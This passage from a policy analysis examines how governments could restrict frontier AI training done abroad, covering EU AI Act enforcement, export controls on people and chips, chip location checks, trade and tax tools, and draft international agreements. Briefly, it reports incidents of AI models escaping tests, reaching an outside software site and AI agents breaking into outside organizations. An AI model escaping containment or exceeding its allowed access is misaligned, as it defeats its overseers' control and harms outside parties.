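A government could therefore attract more developers by building data centers early and keeping them empty. By Epoch AI's method, $12 billion of buildings and grid equipment costs about $1.6 billion a year in depreciation and financing. That would keep 1 GW of powered space ready, and a developer that could move its chips out of the United States or buy new ones could be training there within months. The Gulf campuses come closest to this, but most of their planned capacity is already intended for particular customers, and the chips installed there need American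 approval.

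## Can a restriction reach work done abroad?

A developer that trained its models abroad would still need staff and chips, and usually customers. Its original government, or another one, could set rules for any of these. The EU regulates foreign companies that sell AI to Europeans. The United States limits some of the work its citizens may do for foreign projects and decides who can buy American chips. Governments can also use trade penalties and taxes to reduce what a company or its host country gains from a move.

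These tools work well on companies that want to keep doing business with the country that made the rule. A developer set on training a prohibited model might give up its customers there, but it would struggle to replace its chips.

### How the EU regulates foreign developers

The EU's AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they trained the models and whether the companies are "established or located within the Union or in a third country" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, for example as a download or through a cloud service. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, about a tenth of a recent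 frontier run. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Copyright shows how regulating a product differs from regulating the training itself. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain for training on its pictures, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place there, as Tobitt (2025) reported. By contrast, the EU's AI Act requires anyone who sells a general-purpose model there to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission's *Recital 106*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this duty no matter where the developer copied the works.

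The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving more time to companies that use AI for "high-risk" purposes such as screening job applicants (Euronews (2025)). The resulting amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They moved the deadline for such uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products to August 2028. They also clarified the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to inspect companies remotely and on site (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

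The duties on general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

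Foreign developers have complied unevenly. The Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. A few days after enforcement began, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). The large American developers had published at least some, though the typical grade for transparency was a C. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the researchers found a summary. So the rule has changed what American companies disclose, and they have not moved or left the market, but it has had much less effect on Chinese companies.

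The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

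Checking what developers report will be difficult. The Commission's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

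### Developers that don't need the EU market

The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out that enforcement requires a developer to be within reach of European regulators, which the Act can't guarantee. A Chinese company with no European office or revenue has little to lose from a fine. It can publish its model's weights for anyone to download, and a later order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

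The EU can still regulate European companies that use such a model. If a developer excludes the EU from its terms but a European company builds the model into a product, the company takes on the developer's duties under the Commission's guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). But regulators have to know who is using the model. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

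A developer may also keep a model to itself. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties nevertheless run from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. The two positions are compatible if the developer eventually sells the model in the EU. If it never does, the duties may not apply.

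Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a company can trigger the Act without releasing a model if it builds the model into a system for its own use in the EU. The Act might also apply if staff in Europe used the output of a system running abroad. But its preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer would therefore probably be covered if it used a secret model to run its public chatbot, but probably not if it trained the same model in Texas and only studied it there.

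The question became practical in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. The law firm CMS found it unclear whether the EU's AI Act would cover a model that Europeans could not use but that was used to hack computers in Europe (*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). The EU is now investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke into outside organizations, which raises a similar question about models that escape from tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

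Lawmakers can close part of this gap. California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. This helps California because leading developers are based there. If the EU adopted the same requirement, it could still have trouble inspecting a laboratory in another country.

### Binding citizens and companies wherever they work

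A state can also regulate its own people abroad. Since October 2022, American export rules have required a license for "U.S. persons" to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if no American product is involved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

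Within days of the rule, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. American equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. Chinese chip companies also lost experienced engineers and managers. Because the rule came with limits on equipment sales, it is hard to say how much of the later disruption came from losing these people.

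Some people kept their jobs by changing nationality. The founder of AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, gave up American citizenship and continued to run the company.

US export rules already cover some AI training. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that Americans might need a license to help train AI models for Chinese companies if they knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Congress could go much further by forbidding American companies and citizens from taking part in any training run above a certain size, anywhere in the world. American developers then couldn't avoid a domestic ban by renting a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

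Such a law would have to anticipate workarounds. A company could do the work through a foreign subsidiary, which export rules generally don't treat as a U.S. person. American sanctions on Iran address this by also covering foreign companies that Americans own or control. A company could also move its legal home abroad. After many American companies did this to save tax, Congress decided to keep treating a company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. A similar test would catch a developer that moved its registration to Singapore but kept its investors.

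A rule that covers U.S. persons could stop applying to researchers who move abroad. Many researchers at American laboratories are foreign citizens, and most of them would stop being U.S. persons once they gave up their American residence and employer. American citizens could renounce their citizenship. Both groups would still be liable for anything illegal they did before leaving, including taking a model's weights without a required license, but the United States would have little legal control over what they trained afterward. The rule would be strongest in the first months after a ban, before a new foreign company could assemble a team without Americans.

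### Attaching conditions to chips

A government that controls a scarce input can set terms for buyers in other countries. American export controls cover chips made in the United States and many made abroad with American technology, so they reach the factories in Taiwan that make most AI chips. To get a license, a buyer may have to accept security measures, inspections or limits on its customers, as in the United Arab Emirates. A future license could also forbid training runs above a certain size.

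In 2020 the United States barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a license, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Revenue at Huawei's consumer business, which sells its phones, fell by almost half in 2021, though some of the fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand. In 2023 Huawei returned with a phone that used an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory. The restriction set Huawei back about three years in the phone market and gave Chinese chipmakers a large customer.

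AI chips are harder to replace because Huawei still makes far fewer of them than Nvidia. Smuggling and existing stocks are more immediate problems than substitution. Some researchers and lawmakers want to detect smuggling by checking where chips are. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

One method of locating a chip uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a key that only this chip holds. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message is sent, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Johor could easily answer a server in Singapore in that time. One in Beijing, about 4,400 kilometers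 from Singapore, would need at least 44 milliseconds.

Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can't seem closer unless someone extracts the key or relays the message to a copy of the key. The method therefore needs tamper-resistant chips and many trusted servers. It also shows only where a chip is, so a forbidden training run on licensed chips in an approved data center would pass every check.

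Chips already sold are a bigger weakness, as in the Gulf, unless the supplier has built in a way to disable them. But a developer that wants to lead the industry can't rely on them for long. If the world's stock of AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, like the computing power of new chips, a cluster that gets no new chips will see its share of that stock fall to 16 percent of its original level in two years.

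A ban on models above a fixed size is much easier to break with old chips. Suppose a government forbids training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second and might sustain 40 percent of that in training, so ten thousand of them would reach the limit in about nine and a half months. Ten thousand H100s are roughly 0.3 percent of the AI computing capacity that was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025.

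### Trade penalties and border charges

Governments can put pressure on the country that hosts the activity by restricting trade with it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did this from the start. From 1990, its members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to those countries. They later banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that stayed outside to attract chemical factories would have lost most of its export market, and its own industries would have lost their foreign suppliers.

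Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals. It is unclear how much the trade rules contributed, because rich members also paid developing countries to switch, and chemical companies found affordable substitutes. The members rarely had to carry out the threat, which may mean that it worked or that most countries would have joined without it.

The members also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell from a product how a factory had made it. AI models raise the same difficulty. A regulator can test what a model does, but may not be able to tell from the finished model where the developer trained it or how much computing the training used.

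Membership did not end cheating either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although members had agreed to stop making it by 2010. Researchers used air measurements to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. The cheating lasted several years even though the gas was detectable in the atmosphere, and a training run leaves no comparable trace.

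The EU's carbon border charge is a milder trade measure. Importers of steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the carbon emitted in making them, at about the price European producers pay, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A steelmaker that moved to a country without a carbon price would save nothing in carbon costs on the steel it sold back to Europe.

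There is little evidence yet of the charge's effect. It began in January 2026, but importers will not start buying certificates for that year's goods until February 2027. The EU is also phasing it in as European producers lose their free permits. In 2026, an importer whose steel is as clean as the EU's benchmark pays for only 2.5 percent of the steel's emissions.

In models, border charges reduce leakage but leave most of it in place. Border charges cut average leakage from 12 to 8 percent in the comparison by Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford. A charge on imports can't stop cheaper fuel from raising emissions abroad, and it doesn't cover goods that a foreign factory sells to third countries.

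For AI, a border charge might offset what companies save under a weaker testing rule. It would be little use against a prohibited model, because a government that considers a model too dangerous to train doesn't want to let companies pay for permission.

### Taxing away the gain from moving

The global minimum tax is meant to make moving less profitable. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinationals with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 percent tax in each country where they operate. If a company pays only 9 percent in one country, that country can collect the missing 6 percent. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if the home country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven therefore gains little by keeping its rate low, since another government may collect the difference.

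Dozens of countries have applied the tax since 2024. Several low-tax hosts, including Ireland, Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, introduced their own top-up taxes rather than leave the revenue to other countries. These governments changed their rules without a trade penalty, which is the clearest sign that the design works.

The United States refused to take part. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. A country can still charge its own top-up on profits the companies earn there. But if it drops that tax to attract an American developer, other participating countries can no longer collect the difference. The United States has a separate minimum tax on foreign profits, with different rules.

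The tax also has an exception that matters for data centers. Because the tax targets profits that companies move on paper, they can exclude a profit equal to a percentage of their buildings, equipment and payroll in a country. For buildings and equipment, the rate is 7.4 percent in 2026, so a company that owned and used a new $38 billion site could earn about $2.8 billion there in a year before owing any top-up tax. Malaysia's special 10 percent tax rate could therefore remain valuable to an operator with expensive machines.

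Under a similar system for AI, other countries could impose safety requirements on a developer whose host country had none. This would work only if those countries had some hold over the developer, such as offices, customers or chips.

### What could stop a prohibited training run?

The ranking below is for a developer that has decided to train a prohibited model abroad and is willing to lose money. It would be different for an ordinary company facing a testing requirement, because access to a large market is probably the most effective tool in that case.

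| Rank | Tool | What the developer needs to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions on chips | Enough existing, smuggled or rival chips |
| 2 | Rules on citizens and companies | A foreign company and a team without the state's citizens |
| 3 | Trade penalties against the host | A host that can bear the losses |
| 4 | Market access | Other customers, or a backer who doesn't need any |
| 5 | Minimum taxes and border charges | Money |

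Chip conditions come first because they don't depend on the developer's nationality or on whether it ever sells the model. But they would take effect slowly against a developer that already had a data center, and might not stop a training run just above a fixed computing limit. Rules on citizens and companies could cover some of the time before chip conditions take effect. An American developer that announced a move abroad would need its staff and weights at once, and the government could forbid it to use either there. These rules wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer with Chinese staff.

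Trade penalties rank third because they put pressure on the host government, which can enter the data center and switch off the power when a distant regulator can't. A small country that depends on exports might do so quickly. The United States or China could probably withstand the pressure, and if only a few countries imposed the penalty, the host could still trade with others.

Denying market access is a weak penalty only against a developer that doesn't need revenue. If the United States closed its market to any company that trained a prohibited model abroad, a developer like Anthropic would lose much of its income and probably couldn't pay for its next data center. The ban wouldn't affect the budget of a state-funded laboratory that kept its model secret.

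## How many countries must an AI agreement cover?

The United States and China are two of the 193 members of the United Nations, but they host about 82 percent of the world's AI computing. If every member except these two signed an agreement to limit frontier AI, it would cover less than a fifth of that computing. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of an agreement's coverage, the share of the activity that falls under its rules.

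A pact between the United States and China would cover nearly all of today's frontier training, but it would become less effective over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less computing, so countries outside the pact would need fewer chips each year to catch up.

### Coverage under three memberships

The United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing and China about 10 percent. An older estimate by Epoch AI, for May 2025, gave the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent, but it counted clusters of AI chips and may have missed small foreign sites. By these estimates, between 10 and 18 percent of the world's AI computing is outside the two countries.

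| Members | AI computing on their territory | Frontier training | Main AI chip designers | Factories for leading AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Probably most | Four of five | Few, though its export rules reach factories abroad |
| United States and China | 82% | Nearly all | All five | Few, apart from China's own |
| Both, plus Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Somewhat more than 82% | Nearly all | All five | Nearly all |

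The United States could cover more than the American figure on its own, because some foreign data centers belong to American cloud companies. A rule that bound American companies everywhere would reach part of the foreign 28 percent. It would not reach Chinese developers, who are the closest competitors.

Adding China raises coverage by only 10 percentage points of computing, but it brings in almost all the remaining developers at the frontier.

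Including the chip-producing states would bring little more computing under the agreement, but it would give members much more control over who can acquire additional computing. Taiwan's TSMC makes the processors and does the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory, according to Epoch AI's supply-chain data. South Korean companies make most of that memory, the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the chips, and Japan supplies other equipment and materials. Taiwan's membership would be awkward because China claims the island and would probably not let it sign as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which suggests one way around the problem.

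Percentages can also mislead because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The 18 percent outside the United States and China, about 3 million H100-equivalents, is several times what a frontier training run uses. Europe 2031's forecast implies that this share will still be about 16 percent in 2031, but of a much larger stock.

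### What the draft agreements would require

Researchers have been drafting treaties of this kind since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The much more detailed MIRI draft would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

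Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a hundredth of a recent frontier run, and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. They could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. If each chip sustains 40 percent of its top speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

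To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, power consumption data, intelligence and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips, because nobody can yet reliably verify remotely what the chips are doing. The United States and China would form the initial executive council, and each could veto its decisions.

Countries that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one began working toward superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think American and Chinese influence, security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure would persuade nearly all countries to join.

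The lower the cap, the more countries an agreement has to include before its members can be confident that nobody is exceeding it. With 1,000 H100s, a country outside the agreement could exceed 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in about a month, but a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would take eight years.

An earlier MIRI agenda, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), recommends that countries first build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt frontier AI together. It does not propose membership rules, and it lists how international a halt would have to be among some 400 open questions. It also considers scenarios without an agreement, in which the United States could try to control AI worldwide on its own or rival powers could threaten to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in both cases and low under a coordinated halt.

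Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China sign while some weaker states stay out, and asks how such an agreement should end. None of the eight comparable arms control and environmental treaties or treaty pairs that Finke examined defines what would count as achieving its purpose. Most only explain how a dissatisfied member can leave.

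| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Barnett and Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | All but the smallest clusters must be in monitored sites | A cap on the computing used in a training run | Controls on specialized chips, with details still to be worked out |
| Monitoring | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers | Members can't switch off each other's data centers | Left as research questions |
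| Non-members | No AI chips; sanctions or disruption if they seek superintelligence | Pressure to join | Left as research questions |
| Ending | When safety methods have years of success behind them, among other conditions | After five years, unless members extend it or agree on conditions for raising the cap | When there is justified confidence that progress can resume safely |

Finke would also let members withdraw, with four months' notice, after an extraordinary event. This would apply if an outsider acquired enough chips to match the members and started building a data center to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond before the outsider overtook them.

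That withdrawal clause could make governments more willing to sign, but it would also let a single outsider end the agreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, ended in a similar way when the United States withdrew in 2002. President Bush cited the threat of attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of which were party to the treaty. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

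### Free riders, entry thresholds and clubs

Economists have studied partial agreements mainly in climate policy, where a country that stays out can benefit from other countries' emissions cuts without paying for its own. Suppose ten similar countries can each limit an activity at a cost of 10, and each limit is worth 3 to every country, including the one that adopts it. If all ten act, each gains 30 and pays 10, for a net gain of 20. But a country that drops out while the other nine continue gains 27 at no cost, which is 7 more than it would gain by staying.

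Only a group of four is stable in this example. Its members gain 2 each, and if one left, the other three would each be giving up 10 for a benefit of 9, so they would stop too. In a group of five, any member could leave and still benefit, because the other four would continue. Scott Barrett reached a similar result in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), finding that treaties often attract few stable members when they would achieve the most.

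A treaty can discourage free riding by taking effect only when enough countries have joined. If all ten countries had to sign, a country that refused would get 0 instead of 20. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals.

These clauses have two weaknesses. The other nine countries would gain 17 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may doubt that they would abandon the agreement. A strict clause also gives every required member a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires 44 named states to ratify it, and three decades later it is still not in force.

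If an AI agreement required its members to hold a minimum share of the world's AI computing, that threshold would in practice decide which of the two leading countries, the United States and China, had a veto. Any threshold above 28 percent would give the United States one, because all other countries together have at most 28 percent. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above 90 percent.

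In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus instead proposed penalizing countries that stay out. In the ten-country example, a country always saves 7 by staying out, because its own limit costs it 7 more than it gains from that limit. Any penalty larger than 7 therefore makes joining the better choice, however many countries have already joined. In Nordhaus's simulation of 15 regions, the only groups that were stable without penalties cut emissions very little. With a moderate carbon price, a tariff of a few percent on everything outsiders exported to members was enough to bring in most regions.

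### Which of these assumptions fit AI

Emission cuts add up, so half the participation brings roughly half the benefit. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett contrasts them with efforts such as eradicating smallpox, where one country that still has the disease can reinfect the others. Rules on testing AI models and reporting incidents are closer to emission cuts, since each tested model is somewhat less likely to cause harm, whatever happens elsewhere. If one superintelligent system anywhere could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, a ban on such systems is more like eradicating smallpox.

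Whether countries would want to free ride depends on what they think the technology will do. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A government that believes this has even more reason to defect than in the climate example, because a rival's restraint would give it a chance to win. But a government has nothing to gain by building superintelligence first if it expects the technology to escape everyone's control. It would want to stop if it could be sure others had stopped too, which makes verification more important than penalties.

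The findings in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Bernie Sanders, quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such statements are easy to make while no agreement exists to test them.

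Clubs may work better for AI than for climate policy, because members could withhold chips, which outsiders can't easily get elsewhere. Doing so would also cost members little at present. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production now limits how fast the world can add AI computing, so a manufacturer that lost a foreign customer could sell the same chips to someone else. That might change under a strict agreement. If members stopped large training runs, they would need fewer new chips, and their chipmakers would want to sell to outsiders.

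### How falling computing needs create new havens

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to the figure Scher and colleagues use. A run that needs 100 units of computing today would need about 33 in a year, 11 in two years and less than 4 in three. A country with 4 percent of the computing the run needs today could therefore host it in three years without buying more chips.

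The best-known estimate of this rate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which compared models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computing needed to reach the same performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, though the data were compatible with halving times from 5 to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found somewhat faster but broadly consistent rates. Given that result, and because AI now does more of the research itself, the slow end of the range looks less likely than the fast end.

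The table applies these rates to a training run that takes 500,000 H100s today and assumes that the run lasts equally long each time.

| H100s needed for the same ability | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 276,000 | 177,000 | 95,000 |
| In two years | 152,000 | 63,000 | 18,000 |
| In three years | 84,000 | 22,000 | 3,400 |

At the middle rate, the data center that OpenAI paused in Britain, which might have grown to 31,000 chips, would be large enough for such a run within three years. Only a few countries outside the United States and China have a single site that could host one today, but dozens might by 2030.

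The chip stocks of countries outside the agreement matter as much as the rate. A country with 20,000 H100s, 4 percent of what the run takes today, would need about 37 months to reach today's frontier if it could buy no more chips. It would need only about 20 months if its stock grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of new chips does. Denying it chips would nearly double how long an agreement delays it.

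The rate also depends on research, much of which happens in the countries most likely to sign. If halting research there halved the rate of progress, the 37 months would become more than six years. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want members to restrict research on better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and concede that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

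Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs 7.2-fold by itself. Another single advance of that size would shorten the 37 months to 14.

An outsider that reaches today's frontier may still lack the ability that members want to prevent. If that ability takes ten times as much computing as today's best models, the outsider would need a little over two more years at the middle rate. Nobody knows how much more computing it would take, so members could not tell how much time they had left.

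### Does one holdout make restraint futile?

If only cautious countries restrict AI, less cautious ones will take the lead. Scher and colleagues accept this argument even though they want a treaty. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if China joined the pause, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years. Even near-universal membership might not be enough. The nuclear nonproliferation treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after announcing its withdrawal. The world has survived these exceptions, but it might not survive even one exception to an AI agreement if the danger is a system that nobody can control.

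Members would also give up benefits that a holdout kept. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. If the holdout developed superintelligence anyway, members would lose those benefits and still face the danger.

The case for a partial agreement starts with delay, which gives governments more time to act. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 15 percent chance that researchers find a reliable way to control such systems or that the remaining holdouts join. A six-month delay would then have an 8 percent chance of lasting until one of these happened, and a two-year delay would have a 28 percent chance.

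An agreement that covers only some countries also makes AI work in the others easier to monitor. If inspectors covered the United States and China, which have 82 percent of AI computing, intelligence agencies could concentrate on the remaining countries, where few companies have the staff to train a frontier model. Each country that joins makes joining more attractive to the next, because the members control more of the chip supply and the next country has fewer rivals outside the agreement to fear.

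The objection is strongest against an American ban meant to prevent superintelligence permanently. It is much weaker against a pact between the United States and China, because the next developer would have to assemble a team and obtain chips against the wishes of both countries. Such a pact would still need to control chips and recruit more members before the computing needed to develop superintelligence falls too far. The objection has little force against testing rules, which reduce risk from the models they cover even if some countries don't adopt them.

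### The American and British proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would start with the United States alone. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill had long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

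Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a reason for binding rules, but it leaves open what would happen if China continued. To deal with that, the bill directs the new department and the State Department to seek agreements against superintelligence, and makes export controls part of the policy. The pause might well outlast the American lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, because the new department would have to be set up before it could write any rules.

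Sanders's earlier bill, from March 2026, contains a penalty for outsiders much like Nordhaus's. It would halt data-center construction at home and, during the halt, ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. To qualify, a country would need laws that require government approval of AI products before release, share AI's economic gains with workers, and ensure that new data centers create union jobs and do not raise electricity bills. Few countries, if any, would qualify soon, and the United States itself has no such laws. Allies and rivals would both lose access to American chips, which would give them a reason to develop their own. A club that required only training limits and inspections would probably attract more members.

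The British government has taken the opposite approach, with many members and modest duties. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four parts:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
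- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so its members host at least about 87 percent of the world's AI computing. Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members. The compact's weak commitments are a bigger problem than these gaps in membership. Its published outline has no cap on training, no rules on chips and no penalty for staying out, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. The compact would do little to stop a determined developer, but it could still establish common standards for testing and reporting, which are useful even with gaps in coverage.

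Both approaches need American and Chinese consent to go much further. Trump told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The same week, while China's president was in Washington for a state visit, Representative Ro Khanna called for a narrower agreement on basic inspections and safety standards, which only the United States and China would need to sign.
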